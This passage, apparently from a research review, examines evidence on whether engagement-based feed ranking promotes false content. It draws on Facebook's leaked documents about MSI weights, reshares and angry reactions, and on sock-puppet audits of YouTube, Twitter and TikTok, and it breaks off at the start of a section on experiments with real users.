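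To learn whether people reply to think something through, to correct an error or to attack the author, researchers would need the text of replies to both low- and high-credibility posts, a record of whether each user had read the linked article, and each user's answer to whether they wanted more posts like the one they replied to. X could then test the effect on the feed by giving randomly chosen users different reply weights and measuring both their exposure to low-credibility sources and their satisfaction. If a higher weight reduced that exposure without making users less satisfied, the result would support Li and Gao's reading. If it mainly produced posts that people said they didn't want, replies would be a poor signal of quality, however long they took to write.

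### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Survey answers may fail to predict behaviour, and people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. Someone who says they want long reports on tax policy but never opens one may be describing the person they would like to be. In Khambatta and colleagues' study, participants did enjoy the articles chosen by actual preference more.

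The objection is especially strong against Epstein and colleagues' measure, which compares posts with people's values in life, not with what they want to read. A person who values tolerance may want to see intolerant posts to answer them. Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media that many people probably care about seeing a diverse feed, and that this might not be among the 19 values. Epstein also warned that feeds built on values could become "value echo chambers".

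Surveys also produce orders of magnitude less data than engagement, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. If survey answers determined a post's reach, organized groups could try to suppress their opponents' posts by saying they disliked them. People can manipulate engagement too, but giving a false survey answer takes only a moment.

In Epstein and colleagues' data, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted all matched their stated values to some degree. A company could therefore bring its feed closer to those values by giving more weight to follows, likes and reposts, without asking users anything. It is doubtful that this would also make what users saw more accurate, since Li and Gao found that low-credibility posts depend more on reposts.

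### Unwanted posts and false posts

The Twitter audit and the study of values on X measured divisive or unwanted content but did not check whether posts were true. Their findings make it more plausible that a ranking could promote fabricated posts, but they are not evidence that it does.

The outrage loop depends on replies, and posts from low-credibility sources draw relatively few, so the loop may even work against those sources. Individual false claims might still benefit, since the posts with Community Notes depended less on one-click reactions.

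A feed that followed stated preferences perfectly could still misinform people, because a user who believes a doctored photograph may ask for more posts like it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults who assembled news feeds by hand, describes two well-intentioned participants who lacked background knowledge and favoured controversial or attention-grabbing posts, much as an engagement-based ranking would.

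## What Facebook's internal documents and experiments showed

Facebook could test whether its ranking favoured false posts by changing the formula for some users and measuring what they then saw. Most of what outsiders know about these tests comes from Frances Haugen, a former product manager on Facebook's civic integrity team, who disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Many of the documents centre on a change Facebook made to its News Feed in January 2018, which Hagey and Horwitz reported on in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

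### How Facebook set its weights

The change made "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, the main measure of a good post. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Internal memos also gave a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

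Facebook built the first version of MSI in just over a month. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes a December 2017 note on how staff chose the weights. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some people's posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts those people would write. MSI was therefore a proxy for both how much people valued an interaction and how well it kept them posting.

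These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Shorter comments also scored well. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes until late 2020. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word comment from one stranger to another therefore earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, whether it was an insult or a compliment.

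The weights did not follow the survey closely. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and the multipliers reflect this. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, but a bare reshare got five times the weight of a like.

Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But when its data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to users, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of favouring comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

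### Credit for reactions further down the chain

One part of the new ranking, which staff called "downstream MSI", moved a post up if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A user could therefore see a post near the top of the feed because of what friends of friends were predicted to do with it.

A simplified model shows which posts gain from this. Suppose that each person who sees a post contributes m points of interaction on average and reshares it with probability p, and that each reshare reaches n more people. One viewer then leads on average to R = pn further viewers, who lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is less than 1, the expected points from everyone further down the chain are:

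D = m(R + R² + R³ + …) = mR/(1 − R)

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that each reshare reaches 100 people and that the ranking adds D to the viewer's own points at full weight:

| Post | m | p | R | D | m + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's wedding photo | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.22 |
| A local news report | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A rumour about a kidnapping | 1 | 0.8% | 0.8 | 4 | 5 |

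The wedding photo ranks first until the downstream term is added. The rumour then ranks first, even though the viewer is expected to contribute only half as many points to it as to the photo. The news report and the rumour appeal equally to this viewer, and people are 1.6 times as likely to reshare the rumour. But the rumour's downstream score is four times the report's, because its advantage repeats at every step of the chain. The ranking can widen this gap further because each friend's feed applies the same term, so the reshared rumour appears higher and reaches more people than the model first predicted.

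D is the same whether the rumour is true or false. The term helps false posts only if people reshare them more than other posts, and Facebook's researchers thought they did. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote in memos quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, who give no figure. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed showing fewer "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster, and argued that harmful and false posts often went viral before the company could catch them.

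Reshares also made up a large part of what people saw. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* describes a December 2019 report that found users were twice as likely to see reshared posts as posts from pages they followed.

### Angry and "haha" reactions

In November 2019 a Facebook researcher wrote that "shares, angrys, and hahas are much more frequent" on certain kinds of post, including false or low-quality posts about politics, false health claims and anti-vaccine material. This is an association, and some of the reactions may come from people mocking or objecting to claims they recognize as false. The formula gave those reactions the same points as any others. Zuckerberg had publicly suggested that users click "angry" to show that they disliked something, which would have led Facebook to show them more posts of that kind. Facebook's staff saw the same problem with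 comments. According to the December 2019 report, users who commented to complain about a post did not know that the ranking treated the complaint as meaningful engagement.

Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages. In 2017 every reaction emoji counted for five times as much as a like, and in 2018 this fell to four times. In 2019 staff proposed counting "angry", "haha" and "wow" as no more than a like, or as nothing, but a plan to apply different weights worldwide failed at the last minute. One staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out". In early 2020 Facebook cut all the reactions to 1.5 times a like, after research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. That September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to twice a like.

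Merrill and Oremus report that after the cut to zero, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. This is one of the most useful results in the documents because the company changed part of a live ranking and misinformation fell, as its critics had predicted. But Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the reductions were or what the data scientists compared. Facebook made other changes at about the same time, such as ignoring one-character comments, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed their effects with those of the cut.

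Angry reactions were also a small part of the total. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At the original weights, those clicks would have been worth about 2 billion, 55 billion and 63 billion points. The angry weight could have mattered much only for the minority of posts that drew many angry reactions, and those are the posts where the November 2019 memo reported the false content. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accuses the Washington Post, which published Merrill and Oremus's article, of misinforming readers. It retells the story as one about engineers who had to decide how much weight to give five new signals.

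Facebook's main defence against posts it suspected of being harmful was to cut their scores, often by half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts had such high predicted engagement that they scored as much as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### Weighing false content against engagement

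Facebook tested reducing the downstream term's influence on posts about health and on "civic" posts, meaning those about politics and social issues. In early tests, this helped reduce the spread of false content, and the company made the change for both categories in spring 2020.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, briefed Zuckerberg on a proposal to extend the change to all posts. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think the company could "go broad". "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. MSI had begun as a stand-in for users' well-being, but Facebook's leadership was now requiring that a measure against false content not materially reduce it.

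Staff working on countries at risk of violence had a practical reason to want the wider change. The civic version relied on software that decided which posts were civic, and Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, acknowledges that this software missed many posts in those countries. Fact-checkers covered them poorly too. The plan was to compare three changes that did not depend on recognizing what a post was about:

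- removing the downstream term for all posts
- lowering the rank of posts at least two reshares away from the original
- slowing posts that were moving quickly from one reshare to the next

The test was to last a month and cover 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three-quarters of those users would get one of the changes, and the rest would be the control group. Staff would then measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of visits to Facebook.

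The plan describes each change as having "proven effects" on misinformation, although the downstream term's effects had been proven only for civic and health posts. In the comments, a colleague pointed out that the data linking long reshare chains to misinformation came only from the US. Another employee replied that Facebook had already lowered the rank of deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had seen inflammatory content decrease, and that the new experiment would give firmer evidence. The plan shows what the staff believed and how they meant to test it, but it contains no results.

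Considerations other than engagement also affected these decisions. According to another internal Facebook memo, public policy staff usually reviewed significant changes to the ranking. Metz found a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 for the angry reaction would be "more externally defendable". The company also sometimes accepted some loss of engagement. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal in 2021 that Facebook was giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, because the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects.

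### Carol Smith and two other test accounts

In 2019 Facebook researchers created three test accounts to see where the platform's recommendations would lead a new user. The first posed as a user in India, and the other two posed as Americans, a conservative named Carol Smith and a liberal named Karen Jones. According to CBS News, all three engaged only with content that Facebook recommended.

Within days, Facebook was steering Carol towards QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of child abusers in the US elite. Karen began to see memes calling the Republican senator Mitch McConnell "Moscow Mitch". The Indian account's feed filled with violent images related to border fighting between India and Pakistan, and the researcher who ran it wrote of seeing more images of dead people in three weeks than in a lifetime. Only Carol's case clearly involves false claims, because the memes about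 McConnell were partisan and graphic images of a conflict may be genuine.

The accounts show that the system could quickly lead a willing user to a conspiracy theory. They don't show how often this happened to real people, because there was only one account of each kind and each followed whatever Facebook offered, while most people ignore the great majority of recommendations. The exercise tested recommendations of groups and pages as well as the order of posts, so it provides little evidence about the MSI weights. Facebook called Carol's account "a perfect example" of research that improves its systems, and said it had helped inform the decision to remove QAnon from the platform.

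### A feed almost without ranking

The documents also contain evidence that ranking as a whole does not favour bad content. In February 2018 a researcher switched off almost all News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) describes the internal report, which the researcher wrote while the test was still running.

Users hid 50% more posts, and MSI fell by 20%. They saw more posts from groups, and twice as many from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also spent longer scrolling to find something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and Facebook earned more. But the number of visits was falling. The researcher wrote that "integrity bad metrics still shot through the roof", even though the experiment kept a first filter against harmful content.

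Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, made the same argument in public. In remarks that Media Matters quotes, he said people would see more misinformation and hate speech without ranking, because ranking works like a giant spam filter.

This result is compatible with the tests of the downstream term, because the experiments used different baselines. Suppose that 4 of every 100 posts in the normal feed are harmful, that removing the downstream term would cut this to 3, and that removing all ranking would raise it to 6. Critics who say that part of the formula spread harmful posts and Clegg, who could say that the ranking as a whole held them back, could then both be right. Removing the ranking removed both the predictions of engagement and the penalties that normally limited low-quality posts. The researcher noted that Facebook usually reduced the reach of posts from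 unfollowed pages "massively", because users complained about them.

A fault in the live system later showed how much such penalties can matter. The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* describes a 2022 internal document about the fault, which engineers first noticed in October 2021. The News Feed had stopped demoting dubious posts that outside fact-checkers had reviewed, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

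The February 2018 test may not reliably predict what would happen without ranking. "Bad metrics" could refer to several kinds of harmful content, and Kantrowitz does not report how much of the increase was misinformation. Unlike the chronological feeds in most studies, the test feed also included posts from pages that users had never chosen to follow.

Users also had no time to adapt. They entered the test with friends, groups and pages they had collected while the ranking was hiding most of the dull ones. "Is Ranking Good?", a May 2018 presentation that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, argued that with a good ranking, accepting a friend one barely knows has almost no downside, because the friend's posts will rarely appear, and that bad content can travel further through the resulting network. With an unranked feed,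 people might eventually have dropped many of those connections. But they might instead have left Facebook altogether, as Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) points out, and then the extra advertising income would have disappeared too.

The income result complicates the common explanation that companies rank feeds by engagement to show more advertisements. The unranked feed would have been the better choice for showing as many advertisements as possible that month. Facebook kept the ranked feed, although it brought in less per visit, presumably because it expected ranking to keep people coming back.

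### What the leak leaves out

Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking" quotations to suggest that Facebook ignored research it found inconvenient. He argued that researchers propose many changes, some with drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so a rejected proposal isn't proof of bad faith. Facebook did eventually act on research when it cut the weight of the angry reaction and removed the downstream term for civic and health posts, which supports part of this defence. But Clegg did not dispute the findings about reshares or publish the data behind them.

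The selection of documents is still a weakness. Haugen worked on integrity, and documents from that part of the company are more likely to describe harm than those from teams that studied what users enjoyed. The public has seen only some of what she disclosed. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists the documents that the news site Gizmodo released after outside experts had reviewed them. Gizmodo withheld parts one and three of a numbered series of staff notes on the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information.

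A company's internal posts also mix finished experiments with hunches and plans. An analysis from November 2018, for example, found that BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the posts linking to them had more negative comments, and that the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. Its author concluded that Facebook's incentives did not match its mission. The ranking may not have caused the pattern, since a shocking article can attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Political parties and publishers told Facebook that the 2018 change had pushed them to post more negative material, but both stood to gain or lose from the ranking.

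The largest gap in the published accounts is that they seldom give effect sizes. The documents support a direction of effect for the downstream term, deep reshares and the angry reaction, and in each case the staff's evidence came from changing the live ranking. But a reader can't tell whether removing the downstream term cut views of false civic posts by 2% or by 40%, and the case for extending the removal depends on the size of that cut. *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (Slate, 2021) asks for the documents so that academics can judge where the company's research was conclusive.

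Since then, Facebook has also made numerous changes to its feed that pushed down news and posts on political and social issues, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The paper notes a concern that this could leave people more open to misinformation, because exposure to news tends to reduce false beliefs.

### Later disclosures about scam advertisements

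More recent documents from Meta, Facebook's parent company, concern fraud in paid advertisements. Horwitz (2025), by then at Reuters, reported Meta's internal estimate that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. The company had also projected that scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

According to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, people who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. This resembles the problem with angry reactions, and it means that the people most easily deceived see the most scam ads. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspected scammers higher prices to discourage them, but this also meant that Meta earned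 more from those who paid.

In May 2026 Santa Clara County, California's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) added the allegation that Meta barred the team that vets questionable advertisers from any action that could cost more than 0.15% of total revenue. On Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion, the limit would be roughly $300 million. A Meta spokesman had said in November 2025 that the company fights scams aggressively and that neither its users nor honest advertisers want them. The county's lawyers based the complaint on their own investigation and public documents, but it draws heavily on the Reuters reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

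## Audits with automated accounts

Facebook's researchers created only one Carol Smith, so nobody can tell how much of what that account saw was due to chance. Outside researchers run the same kind of test with dozens or thousands of sock puppets. They don't need the company's permission, and they can compare accounts that differ in a single respect.

### How a sock-puppet audit works

Researchers create new accounts, keeping details such as age and device as similar as possible. They then give each account a history for the ranking to learn from, usually watched videos on YouTube and TikTok and often a list of followed accounts on X. A program opens each feed at set times and records what appears. The researchers label the recorded posts, for example by checking links against a list of unreliable websites, and compare the feed with a baseline, such as the same account's chronological feed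 or the feed of an account with a different history. Identical accounts rarely get identical feeds, so careful researchers also run duplicate accounts to measure how much feeds vary by chance.

An audit estimates what the platform shows to an account that behaves as the program does. It leaves out the choices of real users, who change what the ranking offers them next by skipping posts, searching and following links from friends. An audit also can't show how many people resemble its accounts, because researchers decide how many accounts of each kind to create.

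### 100,000 accounts on YouTube

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. It then opened its YouTube homepage, started one of the training videos and followed the "up next" suggestion 20 times.

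To place a video on the political scale, the researchers found Twitter users who had mentioned it and counted the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) figures that those users followed. The video's slant is (R − L)/(R + L), which runs from −1 to +1.

The first homepage video came from the account's own category 58.0% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. Following the suggestions hardly made the videos more extreme. Among the very-right videos that very-right accounts saw, the average slant rose from 0.77 to 0.79 over the 20 steps, and the change on the left was about as small.

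The finding most relevant to false content concerns 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as politically problematic. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, yet 36.1% of the accounts came across at least one. A small share of recommendations can reach many accounts because each account sees many recommendations. For example, if an account sees 40 recommendations and each has a 1% chance of coming from such a channel, the account has a 33% chance of seeing at least one. The paper's counts imply that, over the whole trail, these channels made up 1.4% of recommendations to very-right accounts and 1.0% of those to centrist accounts.

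The list is a poor measure of falsehood because it includes QAnon and conspiracy channels but also socialist and religious conservative ones, whose videos may be accurate. The audit therefore measured the slant and type of channels. Haroon and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click.

### Counterfactual bots

To find out how much of a person's viewing comes from recommendations, researchers need to compare it with what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) approached this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022.

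They chose 125 viewing histories from these records. For each one, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order as the real person, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One account then went on copying the person for another 60 videos, while the other three followed only recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top "up next" suggestion, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video for partisanship and calculated:

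user's contribution = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendations led to

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

The result was positive for all three ways of following recommendations. It was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60. Thirty such videos would therefore add 0.06 to 0.09, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, following YouTube's recommendations led to noticeably more moderate viewing than their own choices did. Another test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

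A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing changes. Accounts copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then copied a moderate one. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked the same as a moderate viewer's. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos.

These findings and the larger audit can both be correct because they use different baselines. Suppose that far-right videos make up 1% of recommendations to a new account, 8% of recommendations to an account with a far-right history, and 20% of what that account's owner watches. YouTube would then recommend far more such videos to that person than to a newcomer, but far fewer than the person would choose.

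Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects users' preferences, but their method supports a narrower claim. The people whose histories they copied had been using YouTube with recommendations on, so some of the viewing attributed to users' preferences may have begun with a suggestion. Because the method compares a person who uses recommendations with a program that follows only recommendations, it doesn't show what the person would have watched if YouTube had no recommendations. It also measures a difference in partisanship, which can't be converted into a percentage of viewing due to the user.

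The result also applies only to recent years. In 2019 YouTube changed its system and said the change had cut viewing of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" from recommendations by 50–70%. The researchers can't recreate the earlier version, so their findings don't refute complaints about it. They also measured partisanship, not truth, and used a single score for each channel.

### Two Twitter feeds side by side

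In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) measured false content during the US midterm elections of November 2022. They created 20 accounts, each of which started by following one candidate in a close Senate race. The candidates were split equally between Democrats and Republicans. Over the following weeks, half of the accounts added people their existing contacts had retweeted, and the other half added people Twitter suggested.

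Twitter restricted two of the accounts, which left 18. Five leaned left, eight were neutral and five leaned right, judging by whom they followed. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, a program recorded the first 50 tweets in each account's ranked feed and the first 50 in its chronological feed, for a total of 90,544 tweets.

The researchers measured information quality in two ways. They checked whether a tweet concerned any of 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the election, such as the claim that using a Sharpie would invalidate a ballot. They also checked whether it linked to a site on the Iffy Index of unreliable sources.

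| Accounts | Feed | Sessions with an election rumour | Unreliable links as a share of tweets | Unreliable links as a share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Chronological | 2.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Left-leaning | Ranked | 0.4% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Neutral | Chronological | 2.6% | 2.5% | 11.0% |
| Neutral | Ranked | 6.0% | 1.3% | 20.0% |
| Right-leaning | Chronological | 14.2% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
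| Right-leaning | Ranked | 28.3% | 0.7% | 29.3% |

For right-leaning accounts, ranking doubled the share of sessions with at least one rumour, from 34 of 240 sessions to 68, a statistically significant difference. The number of sessions with a rumour rose from 10 of 384 to 23 for neutral accounts and fell from six to one for left-leaning accounts, but neither change was significant. The paper's introduction nevertheless mentions the right-leaning and neutral accounts together.

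Links to unreliable sites took up a smaller share of every group's ranked feed than of its chronological feed, but the ranked feed also showed fewer links of any kind. For right-leaning accounts, about 2% of ranked tweets contained a link to an outside site, compared with 19% of chronological ones. Among links alone, the unreliable share was significantly higher in the ranked feed for left-leaning and neutral accounts and about the same for right-leaning ones. The result for left-leaning accounts is fragile, because their ranked feeds contained only 14 unreliable links.

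The share of tweets is the relevant measure of a user's exposure, but the share of links is a better test of whether the ranking favours reliable sites over unreliable ones. On that test, the ranking did no better than chronological order for any group.

In the right-leaning accounts, unreliable links fell by almost 90% as a share of tweets, while rumours, which need no link, became twice as common. Counting only links would have made ranking appear to protect these users. Other studies that label content by source could be misleading in the same way, particularly on platforms that rank links lower.

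The choice of whom to follow had a larger effect than the ranking. Even when tweets appeared in chronological order, right-leaning accounts saw rumours in nearly six times as many sessions as left-leaning ones. Duskin and colleagues also scored the political leaning of tweets' authors from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Ranking moved the average score 0.12 to the right, while the difference between a left-leaning and a right-leaning network was 1.54.

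The accounts never liked, replied to or posted anything. This isolated the effect of the network and avoided spreading rumours during an election, but it also left the ranking with no reactions to learn from. The audit therefore shows what Twitter offered before a feedback loop between a user's reactions and the ranking could begin, so a person who argued with every rumour might have received many more of them.

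The rumour labels identify tweets that concern a rumour, but nobody checked whether each tweet was false. The doubling depends on five accounts, and it may come partly from the wider pool of authors in the ranked feed rather than from the order of the tweets.

### Political slant on TikTok

In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared accounts with each other instead of with a chronological feed, because TikTok's For You feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Every week from late April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones, with faked locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Eighteen accounts watched up to 400 videos from one party's channels, and the other three watched none. All 21 then spent six days on the For You feed, watching each video for up to ten seconds. TikTok's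 bot detection and lost internet connections spoiled many runs, and the team kept 323 of the 567.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos favouring their own party than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos favouring the other party, most of which attacked Democrats. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own write-up of the project, reports that Democratic accounts got anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts got anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time.

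The team tested whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew. They built 48 models in which a video's chance of appearing depended on publicly visible counts, such as likes, comments, shares and followers, and none produced a skew as large as the real one. That rules out a ranking based on these totals, but not one based on predictions for each viewer. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that a hidden measure could explain the skew only if it favoured Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as likes, comments, plays and shares do together, which they consider unlikely. They don't claim to know whether TikTok designed the skew or it emerged from the mix of videos on the platform. The videos used to train the accounts may also have contributed, because the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders.

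This audit measured slant, but the team also made a small check for falsehood by comparing video transcripts with 20,950 headlines that the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact had rated false, unproven or similar. A program scored each pair's similarity in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In every political category, fewer than 1% of transcripts scored 0.7 or higher. This is weak evidence that false videos were rare, because a new false claim matches no old headline and a video that debunks a claim may match it closely.

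*Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), another audit from the same election, used about 200 accounts to study how much news and politics reached accounts with different interests. It examined the topics of videos, not whether they were true.

### How fast TikTok follows an interest

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, published in February 2026, used automated accounts that were each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo used each video's description and hashtags to classify whether it matched the account's interest. If the video matched, the account watched it again, liked it and followed its creator.

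Videos matching an account's interests became markedly more frequent after an average of 66 videos for gaming accounts, 140 for food accounts and 93 for accounts with both interests. At 30 seconds a video, that is about half an hour to 70 minutes. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to food accounts were about food.

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, the accounts interested in both gaming and food reacted to the two topics in the same way, but their feeds settled at an estimated 49% gaming and 18% food. Equal interest therefore doesn't guarantee equal amplification. TikTok may have had more gaming videos, or its algorithm may have predicted that they would hold viewers longer.

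The test measured only topic, and both topics were harmless. It shows how little behaviour TikTok needs to reshape a feed. Someone who lingers on false health videos might receive many more within an hour, but only if TikTok treats those videos as it treats gaming videos. The company may instead limit their reach.

### False cancer claims in TikTok search

Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, measured falsehood directly, though in TikTok's search results and not its feed. In May 2026 they used 30 new accounts to run 84 searches about breast cancer. A language model wrote the searches in three styles, using the titles of posts in a Reddit community for patients as examples. Another model, GPT-5.4-nano, looked at a screenshot from each of the 9,020 results and flagged possible misinformation. Among the 7,199 results that concerned cancer, it flagged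 these shares:

| Style of search | After noticing a symptom | During treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, such as "core needle biopsy breast" | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Other patients' stories | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine or distrust of doctors | 54.1% | 53.5% |

The worst search was "natural ways to reduce breast lump", for which the model flagged 87 of 94 relevant results.

People checked only 50 of the model's labels. The model had wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 videos without misinformation and missed 3 of the 19 that contained it. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of accurate videos throughout, those errors alone could account for the 6–7% in the clinical searches, but not for the 54%. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the 54% to about 60%.

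The large gap between styles partly reflects the content of the searches. Someone who types "breast swelling herbal remedies" is likely to get videos about herbal remedies under any ranking. Some searches, such as "refused chemo breast cancer", were worded to express distrust rather than to find a remedy. Jamie and colleagues had no unranked list of matching videos for comparison, so they can't tell whether TikTok's ranking made false videos more prominent or returned what existed. In the alternative-medicine searches about symptoms, the model flagged 63.8% of the top five results and 48.9% of those in positions 11 to 25. This difference may arise because the ranking favours false videos or because such videos best match the words of the search.

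### Where audits agree and why they differ

In the audits that allow the comparison, people's choices of what to watch or whom to follow affect the politics of what they see more than the ranking does. Recommendations also adapted quickly across the audits. YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting an old political preference after about 30 videos, and TikTok began reflecting a new interest after 66 to 140.

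The audits disagree about political bias even on a single platform. In 2023, Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube accounts trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right video got homepages weighted towards the right. Another YouTube audit published that year, by the team that later ran the TikTok election audit, found a lean to the left. To learn whether the accounts, the video labels or the dates caused the difference, researchers would have to run both designs at the same time and score the videos the same way.

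Audit findings can also become outdated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier TikTok audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after one of the originals. That audit had found that following an account changed the feed most, but in the repeat, watch time had the strongest effect. Small changes to the accounts' interests altered the results, as did a different measure of how much two feeds differed. Mosnar and colleagues also obtained TikTok's records of their automated accounts through a European data-protection request. The records suggested that TikTok had ignored some of the accounts' likes and follows, so an audit can end up testing the effect of likes that the ranking never counted.

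The results are even harder to combine because the accounts behaved differently. Duskin and colleagues' accounts reacted to nothing, Haroon and colleagues' accounts accepted every "up next" suggestion, and the gaming and food accounts liked everything on their topic. Most people's behaviour falls somewhere between these extremes, and an audit with automated accounts cannot show where.

There is much less evidence on false content than on slant. Only Duskin and colleagues compared false claims in a ranked feed with a baseline, and their one significant increase in rumours came from five accounts on a version of Twitter that no longer exists. That result justifies repeating the test on current platforms, but it is too little evidence to establish that engagement-based ranking generally promotes fabricated posts.

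Language models could make such tests cheaper by labelling individual claims, including those without links. In the TikTok election audit, the majority vote of three models agreed with human judges on a video's political stance about 96% of the time. Falsehood is harder to label because it is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 posts are false, and that a model makes errors at the rates found in the cancer audit. It would flag about 8 of the false posts and about 96 of the accurate ones, so more than nine in ten flagged posts would be accurate. People would need to check the flagged posts before using the total to measure exposure.

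Language models could also control the accounts, as GPT-3.5 did on TikTok, and react to each post as a particular kind of person might. It is not yet known whether they would make the choices real people do. Researchers could test this with the browsing records behind the counterfactual bots, by giving a model the first half of a person's viewing history and measuring how well it predicts the second half. If the predictions were accurate, an account controlled by the model could replace one that accepts every recommendation.

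## Experiments that switch real users between ranked and chronological feeds

Several research teams have randomly assigned real users to either a ranked or a chronological feed, which avoids the need to imitate users.

### What random assignment can settle

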